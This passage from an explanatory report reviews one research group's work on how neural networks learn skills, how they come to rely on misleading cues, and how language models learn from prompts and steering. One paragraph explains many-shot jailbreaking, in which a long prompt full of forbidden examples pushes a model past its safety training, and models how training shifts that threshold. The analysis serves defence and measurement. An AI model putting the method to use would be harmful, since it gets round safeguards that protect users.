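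Percolation theory, which describes how isolated links join into one connected cluster, offers an explanation for the third phase. Suppose the training sentences link "man" to "walk" and "stoic," "lawyer" to "walk," and "telephone" to "ring." Because "man" and "lawyer" both link to "walk," a network could infer that a lawyer can be stoic without ever seeing that pair. No chain of links connects "lawyer" to "ring." When the data contain few links, most words sit in small separate clusters, so the network can make few such inferences. As links accumulate at random, the clusters merge, and past a threshold one cluster contains a large share of the words.

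For a simple random network of links, the threshold is

p_c ≈ 1 / √(|E| × |K|)

where p_c is the share of all possible links that must be present, |E| is the number of entities and |K| the number of properties. With 900 entities and 18,000 properties, the large cluster starts to form at about 4,000 links out of 16.2 million possible ones.

The experiment tested the square root in this formula, not the count itself. If the number of properties quadruples while the number of entities stays fixed, the theory predicts that the transition will take twice as much training. Lubana and colleagues trained networks on languages with different numbers of descriptive properties, then rescaled each training time by a power of that number. With a power of 0.5, the transition points for matching descriptions lined up, as predicted.

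The results did not line up that way for unscrambling sentences with descriptions. The training needed for that task grew with the number of properties raised to the power of 1.5, so four times as many properties meant eight times as much training. When the researchers doubled the number of entities, this power rose to nearly 2, while the power for matching descriptions stayed at 0.5. They can't explain the difference, but they suspect an interaction with other things the network must learn. The model therefore predicts how the training needed to learn the underlying structure scales, but it can't yet do this for a skill that depends on that structure, which a regulator or developer would usually care about more.

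### Equal accuracy from different cues

Two networks with the same skill may rely on different features of the data. A network can recognize a fish from its shape or from the water behind it. If nearly every training photograph of a fish includes water, both cues give high accuracy, and the difference shows only when the cues are separated, as in a photograph of a fish on a table. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) call two networks mechanistically similar if their accuracy is unaffected by the same set of changes to the input, such as replacing the background.

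They studied the difference through the loss landscape, an imaginary terrain in which every possible setting of the weights is a location and the network's error is the height. Two well-trained networks sit at two low points. To examine the straight line between them, a researcher blends their weights:

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂

As *t* goes from 0 to 1, the blend changes from the first network into the second. For networks that relied on different cues, the error rose along this straight line but stayed low along a curved path between them. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that a rise along the straight line always means that two networks work differently, unless they differ only in the order of their units. They show this mathematically for a simplified case with one hidden layer and support it with experiments on larger image networks.

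The conjecture helps explain why ordinary fine-tuning can leave a bad habit in place. With small or moderate adjustments, the weights often stay in the same valley, where the network still relies on the old cue. The proposed alternative, connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT), combines three goals during training:

- The network must classify a small set of clean images, without the misleading cue, correctly.
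- The error halfway along the line to the old weights, or at another random point on it, must rise to a set level, which pushes the new weights out of the old valley.
- For each category, the network's average internal response must be similar with and without the cue.

To test CBFT, the researchers added a cue to images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The cue was a tiny box whose position indicated the correct category, so the network could classify an image while relying little on the object. The figures below are for networks trained with the box in 60 percent of images and then fine-tuned on 2,500 clean ones.

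| Test images | Accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy after CBFT |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in its usual position | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Usual box, photograph from a random category | 83.4% | 8.8% |

On clean images the two methods look equally good. The last two rows show that the ordinarily fine-tuned network still followed the box even when the photograph showed something else. After CBFT, the box had almost no effect, and 8.8 percent is close to the 10 percent expected from guessing.

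CBFT did less well when there were 100 categories and the cue appeared in 90 percent of the training images. In that test, the network still followed the cue 46 percent of the time when the photograph was random. Two of the four competing methods did better on this measure, though CBFT had the best accuracy on clean images. CBFT also requires developers to know which cue is misleading and to have examples without it. This is easy when the cue is a box they added themselves, but it may be harder with a social bias, which may be spread across many features.

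NTT Research (2023) promoted CBFT as a way to reduce bias in deep neural networks, and Tanaka suggested that it could help a system set credit limits without relying on gender. In its 2025 announcement of the Physics of AI group, NTT Research credited the group with a bias-removal algorithm for large language models that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had recognized. The company did not name the algorithm or a NIST document. CBFT is the most likely candidate, but the paper's main experiments used image classifiers, not language models. If NTT meant CBFT, its description goes beyond what those experiments tested, even if NIST recognized the algorithm.

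The group has since studied another way of changing trained networks, knowledge editing, which alters a language model's weights to correct a particular fact. According to NTT Research (2025), *Representation Shattering in Transformers* uses synthetic tasks to study how such edits can damage a model's recall and reasoning. An edit aimed at one entity also distorts the internal representations of others, including structure that the model uses to infer facts it has not seen.

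### From small networks to large models

One objection to all this work is that a small network trained on artificial data may not behave like a large one trained on much of the internet. Okawa and colleagues accept this in part. They compare their networks to laboratory animals, which give researchers hypotheses about the human brain but not treatments ready for patients. By that standard, the useful results are general relations, such as the product rule or the effect of concept signal, rather than figures like 6,000 training steps, which apply only to the experiment that produced them.

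In their test on real photographs of celebrity faces, new combinations of attributes generally appeared in order of distance from the training data. One appeared before the network had learned the training combinations, which the researchers attributed to the imbalance between men and women in the data. Some combinations did not reach full accuracy in the available training time.

Park and colleagues used the same collection for two tests of hidden abilities. For gender and smiling, the path in concept space turned sharply, as it had with circles. For gender and hats, the network never learned to produce women with hats from ordinary labels, even after 2 million steps. It did produce them when the researchers adjusted its internal activity, with accuracy rising from about 500,000 steps. This is the best evidence that the gap between having an ability and showing it isn't limited to colored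 shapes. The photographs are small and the attributes few, so the data are realistic but the test is smaller in scale than a commercial system.

Evidence from other models is more scattered. Okawa and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, could give some animals unusual colors but struggled with pandas, perhaps because its training images showed so little variation in their color. This fits their account, but they did not control the training data, so other explanations are possible. The work on misleading cues has firmer support from Juneja and colleagues, who independently found that, on language tasks too, models with a barrier between them relied on different features of the input.

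The clearest dispute is over filtering training data. Okawa and colleagues found that their network needed only about ten images of large blue circles to learn to change color, but more to learn to change shape. They suggested that developers might prevent a harmful ability by keeping the number of relevant images below such a threshold, without having to remove every one. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) cites their work to support the more cautious conclusion that removing only the prohibited images is insufficient, because image generators can combine concepts. This caution seems right. The threshold differed between color and shape even in the toy setting, so it doesn't establish a safe number for a large dataset, and the product rule implies that a model can assemble a missing combination from parts that remain.

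The percolation model is the least tested on realistic data, since Lubana and colleagues tried it only on their artificial language. They suggest looking for comparable structures in Pythia, a family of open language models with copies saved throughout training that researchers can examine. To make a successful forecast there, researchers would first have to identify the structure in ordinary text. Lubana and colleagues could skip that step because they wrote their language themselves.

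## How language models learn from their prompts

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. If a prompt reads "sea: mer, bread: pain, dog:", a capable model will probably continue with "chien," although the prompt doesn't mention French or translation. Interest in in-context learning grew after 2020, when OpenAI introduced the language model GPT-3. *When Context Sticks* (2026) recounts that GPT-3, given only a few examples in its prompt, sometimes performed nearly as well as fine-tuned systems.

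In-context learning is well suited to experiments because a researcher can lengthen a prompt one example at a time and see when the model's behavior changes. Psychologists have long used a similar method to study how people infer a rule from a few cases. Eric Bigelow and Tomer Ullman of Harvard's psychology department worked with Tanaka and Lubana on an early study of this kind on language models.

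### Coin flips and sudden switches

*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) takes its task from research on how people perceive randomness. Most people think a jumbled sequence of eight coin flips looks more random than one head followed by seven tails, though a fair coin is equally likely to produce either. People also avoid long streaks when they try to make up random flips.

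The team gave language models three versions of the task:

- **Generation.** The prompt stated a coin's chance of landing tails, from 5 to 95 percent, and the model wrote out flips. The team collected 200 sequences of 50 flips for each model and setting.
- **Judgment.** The prompt contained a sequence of flips, and the model had to say whether a random process or a non-random algorithm had produced it.
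- **Continuation.** The prompt contained a repeating pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. The researchers measured how much probability the model gave to continuations that kept the pattern going. Only 3 of the 64 possible six-flip continuations do so.

The main models were OpenAI's text-davinci-003, versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-4. They are several generations old, and text-davinci-003 was no longer publicly available by January 2024, so the results describe models from 2023.

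Text-davinci-003 avoided long streaks, as people do. A formula that favors whichever side came up less often in the last five flips reproduced part of this tendency. When the prompt specified exactly 50 percent tails, the newer models mostly alternated heads and tails, so the researchers used 51 percent in their main comparison.

The switches came when the flips in the prompt followed a pattern. In the judgment task, GPT-3.5 was highly confident that a short sequence was random, but past a certain length it rapidly became just as confident that the sequence was not. This happened with all nine patterns tested, though at different lengths. In the continuation task, one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo went from producing random-looking flips to repeating the pattern almost perfectly. Text-davinci-003 changed more gradually on longer patterns and never became fully reliable.

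Bigelow and colleagues explain the switches as a choice among hypotheses. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a probability and updates these probabilities as data arrive. It can average the predictions of all its hypotheses or use only the most probable one. The researchers expected averaging to produce gradual change, so they took the sharp switches as evidence that the models were selecting a single hypothesis.

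Averaging can also produce a fast switch, which weakens that inference. Suppose a learner starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against a pattern. Each flip that fits doubles the pattern's odds, since a fair coin would have matched only half the time. The learner gives the pattern a probability of 3 percent after 5 matching flips, 51 percent after 10 and 97 percent after 15. An S-shaped curve therefore fits the Bayesian account but does not show that the model picks one hypothesis and drops the rest.

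### Competing strategies

With OpenAI's models, the team could observe outputs but could not change the training. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) therefore returned to the synthetic-task method. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on data from Markov chains. A Markov chain is a random process that moves among a fixed set of states, where the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. In a simple weather model, the chance of sun tomorrow might be 80 percent if today is sunny and 50 percent if today is rainy, whatever the weather was earlier in the week.

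Each chain in the experiment had 10 states and its own table of transition probabilities. The researchers drew up a set of between 4 and 2,048 chains, picked one at random for each training sequence, and generated 512 states from it. To predict the next state well, the network had to work out from the sequence how the current chain behaved. The researchers identified four ways of doing this:

| | Using how often each state appears | Using which state follows which |
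|---|---|---|
| **Relying on chains memorized in training** | Blend the memorized chains with similar overall frequencies | Blend the memorized chains with similar transitions (best on familiar chains) |
| **Relying on the prompt alone** | Predict each state as often as it has appeared so far | Estimate the transition table directly (best on new chains) |

To tell which strategy a network was using, the researchers shuffled the states in its prompt, which removes information about their order but preserves their frequencies. They also checked whether its predictions for a new chain leaned toward the chains it had seen in training. A weighted mixture of the four strategies matched the networks' predictions almost perfectly.

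The number of training chains strongly affected which strategy the networks used. After 839 training steps, networks trained on a few chains predicted those well and new ones badly. The error on new chains fell slowly as the number of training chains grew, then dropped abruptly at 64. Above that number, the networks did nearly as well on new chains as on familiar ones.

Longer training could undo this. With 128 chains, a network became good at new chains after about 600 steps, but its error on them later began to rise, while its error on familiar chains did not. The memorizing strategy predicts the training chains slightly better, so training gradually favors it. Okawa and colleagues' advice to train image generators past their first convergence therefore doesn't apply to every task. A network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains, 1,024, before the general strategy appeared.

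Competition may be only part of the explanation. On a different task, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that networks eventually came to use a hybrid strategy that combines memory with information from the prompt. This strategy can help in-context learning emerge, but later displaces it.

### Why memorizing can win late

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) asked why a network would learn a general strategy if memorizing gives a lower error on the training data. They answered by treating training as Bayesian learning, with the strategies as the hypotheses. The team included Park, Tanaka, two Stanford psychologists and Reddy, who was by then at Princeton.

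The account uses log-odds. If a hypothesis has probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Log-odds of 0 mean 50 percent, +2 means 88 percent and −2 means 12 percent. They are convenient because Bayes's rule becomes addition:

new log-odds = old log-odds + weight of the evidence

For the memorizing strategy M against the generalizing strategy G, Wurgaft and colleagues derive

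log-odds of M = γN^(1−α) × ΔL − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower M's average error is than G's on the training data. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two strategies. The researchers estimated each complexity by compressing the strategy's code and data and taking the size of the smallest file. The remaining symbols, α, β and γ, are fitted numbers.

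Early in training, N is small and the complexity term dominates, which favors the simpler, general strategy. The error term grows with N, so memorizing can overtake the general strategy later. A larger variety of tasks makes memorizing more complex and delays the crossover more than proportionally. If the two strategies make nearly the same predictions, ΔL is close to zero and the crossover may never happen.

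With only those three fitted numbers, the formula closely predicted the outputs of networks from 11 training runs, including at stages the researchers had not used for fitting. It held whether the task was estimating the mix of balls in an urn, fitting a line to noisy data, or classifying items. The fitted penalty for complexity was smaller in wider networks, which agrees with the earlier finding that wider networks memorize more readily. The main limitation is that two strategies explain nearly everything in these tasks, while the Markov-chain experiment needed four and a commercial model may have far more.

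### Prompting and steering as changes in belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, applied the same arithmetic to language models that were already trained. "Belief" here means a probability that researchers infer from a model's outputs and doesn't imply a conscious opinion. The researchers combined prompting with steering, or editing a model's internal activity while it runs. To build a steering vector, they averaged the model's activity over inputs that show a trait and subtracted the average over inputs that do not. They then added a multiple of this vector to the activity at one layer.

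Their rule for the model's belief in a trait is

log-odds = b + a × m + γN^(1−α)

The starting belief is b, the steering strength is m, and the number of examples in the prompt is N. The fitted numbers a and γ set how much steering and examples count, respectively, and α makes each further example count for less. Examples act as evidence, while steering acts like a change in the starting belief because it adds the same amount whatever the prompt contains.

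In an invented example, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so N examples add √N to the log-odds. The steering in this example adds 2.

| Examples in the prompt | Chance of the behavior, no steering | Chance with steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% |
| 4 | 12% | 50% |
| 16 | 50% | 88% |
| 36 | 88% | 98% |

The steering here does the work of 12 examples in reaching even odds. In general, the behavior becomes more likely than not at

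N* = [−(a × m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

The researchers tested the rule mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a given statement. Each set matched a persona, such as a psychopath or someone who believes life has no meaning. The prompts contained up to 128 questions answered in character. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the rule's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behavior, and the predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed ones.

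This is relevant to many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a long prompt with examples of forbidden behavior until the model produces it. If safety training only lowers the starting belief, the rule implies that training raises the threshold but doesn't remove it. In the invented example, lowering b from −4 to −8 raises the threshold from 16 examples to 64. A test with 16 examples would then find the behavior in only 2 percent of answers, but a test with 100 would find it in 88 percent. A developer who had measured the whole curve could estimate how many examples make a prompt dangerous and limit or monitor prompts accordingly.

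The forecast still requires measurements of the behavior in question. The researchers tested the rule on held-out steering strengths but not on held-out personas, so they did not show that it can predict the threshold for a behavior nobody has tested. The rule also fits averages better than individual responses. Very strong steering broke the pattern, and in some models, including Microsoft's phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. According to a later paper, *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), the additive rule covers steering that stays on while the model reads the evidence, but not a single edit. A model's current answer may also give no indication of how much evidence lies behind it, and therefore how easily more evidence would change it.

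Other studies look for beliefs inside the model. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that a model's beliefs about a series of numbers lie along curved surfaces in its internal activity, and that steering the model along the curve has fewer side effects than steering it in a straight line. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a model read stories and asked it after each sentence how happy, sad or frightening the text was. The distances between emotions in the model's answers had a correlation of 0.92 with the distances in its internal activity. Lubana is a senior author, but neither Tanaka nor Ullman took part, so the paper continues the partnership's research but may not be part of it.

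### A map of words, and a dispute about copying

The group had already examined a model's internal representations in Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*. The CBS-NTT program supported five of the paper's authors. Another author, Martin Wattenberg, is a computer scientist at Harvard.

The researchers placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple," "bird," "sand" and "math," at random on a four-by-four grid. They took a random walk across the grid, always stepping to a neighboring word, and gave the resulting list to Llama-3.1-8B without mentioning the grid. They measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to valid next words.

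They also averaged the model's internal activity for each word and measured how closely it followed the grid:

E = Σ A_ij × ‖h_i − h_j‖²

The Dirichlet energy is low when the model's average activity is similar for words that are neighbors on the grid. As the prompt grew, the energy fell, and a two-dimensional plot of the activity came to look like the grid. Accuracy began to rise quickly soon after the energy reached its minimum. Larger grids needed longer prompts.

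Familiar meanings persisted in the model's activity. When the researchers arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the strongest pattern was still the normal order of the week. The scrambled order appeared in weaker components, but with enough context the model followed it accurately.

Park and colleagues suggest that the model infers the structure of the grid and uses it to make predictions. To test whether it might instead just copy pairs of words from earlier in the prompt, they calculated how accuracy would rise if a word became predictable after one or two appearances. Neither curve matched the model's actual accuracy. This rules out copying that works perfectly after one or two appearances, but not copying that becomes more reliable with repetition.

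In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Andy Arditi (2026) argues that copying is enough. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied induction circuits in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. These circuits combine two types of attention head, the components that move information between positions in a text. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each position. Induction heads then find what followed earlier appearances of the current word. If "bird" once followed "apple," the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears, which is always a valid prediction on the grid.

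Arditi switched off heads of each type and measured accuracy with long prompts:

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Map of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 90% | clear |
| 32 induction heads | about 40% | still visible |
| 32 previous-token heads | about 30% | disrupted |

Switching off 32 other heads, chosen at random, left accuracy at about 85 percent. Switching off induction heads left the map intact but made accuracy collapse, so the map alone is not enough for the model to do the task.

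Arditi also proposes that the map comes from previous-token heads. The preceding word in a walk is always a neighbor, so these heads mix each word's activity with that of its neighbors. When Arditi gave 16 words random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbors' vectors, one round of mixing produced a recognizable grid. The mixing doesn't explain why the map appears late, since the heads are active from the start. Arditi suggests that *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) may help explain the delay, because it proves, under certain assumptions, that such structure builds up over both the length of the prompt and the layers of the network.

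Park and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct answer, but an independent replication, Jack Ransome's *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, gives their view some support. Removing the three dimensions of activity that contained most of the map lowered accuracy from 89 to 70 percent, while removing three random dimensions had no effect. This suggests that the model makes some use of the map. But the same dimensions may also carry the information about preceding words that the copying circuit needs, so removing them could damage copying too.

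In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) conclude that copying and inference operate together. They mixed walks from a grid and a ring and found the two layouts in separate parts of the model's activity. When they transplanted activity from a grid prompt into a ring prompt, the model favored grid neighbors, including pairs absent from the ring prompt. But the grid prompt may have contained those pairs, so copying could also explain this result. They had also predicted that their version of the energy measure would fall as prompts got longer, but it did not.

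Copying now seems the better explanation for most of the model's success on the grid. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which uses the task to compare model designs, marks the point at which copying becomes possible. The original paper also compares the map with brain scans of people who had seen random walks through a set of pictures. The scans showed a similar structure in regions involved in memory and navigation. If mixing successive items is enough to produce such a map, this similarity is weaker evidence that models and brains infer structure in the same way.

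A stricter test is whether a model can use the map to do something it could not do by copying. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori and colleagues (2026) found that models form the map but often cannot apply it to new tasks that depend on the layout. Even the best reasoning models they tested had trouble.
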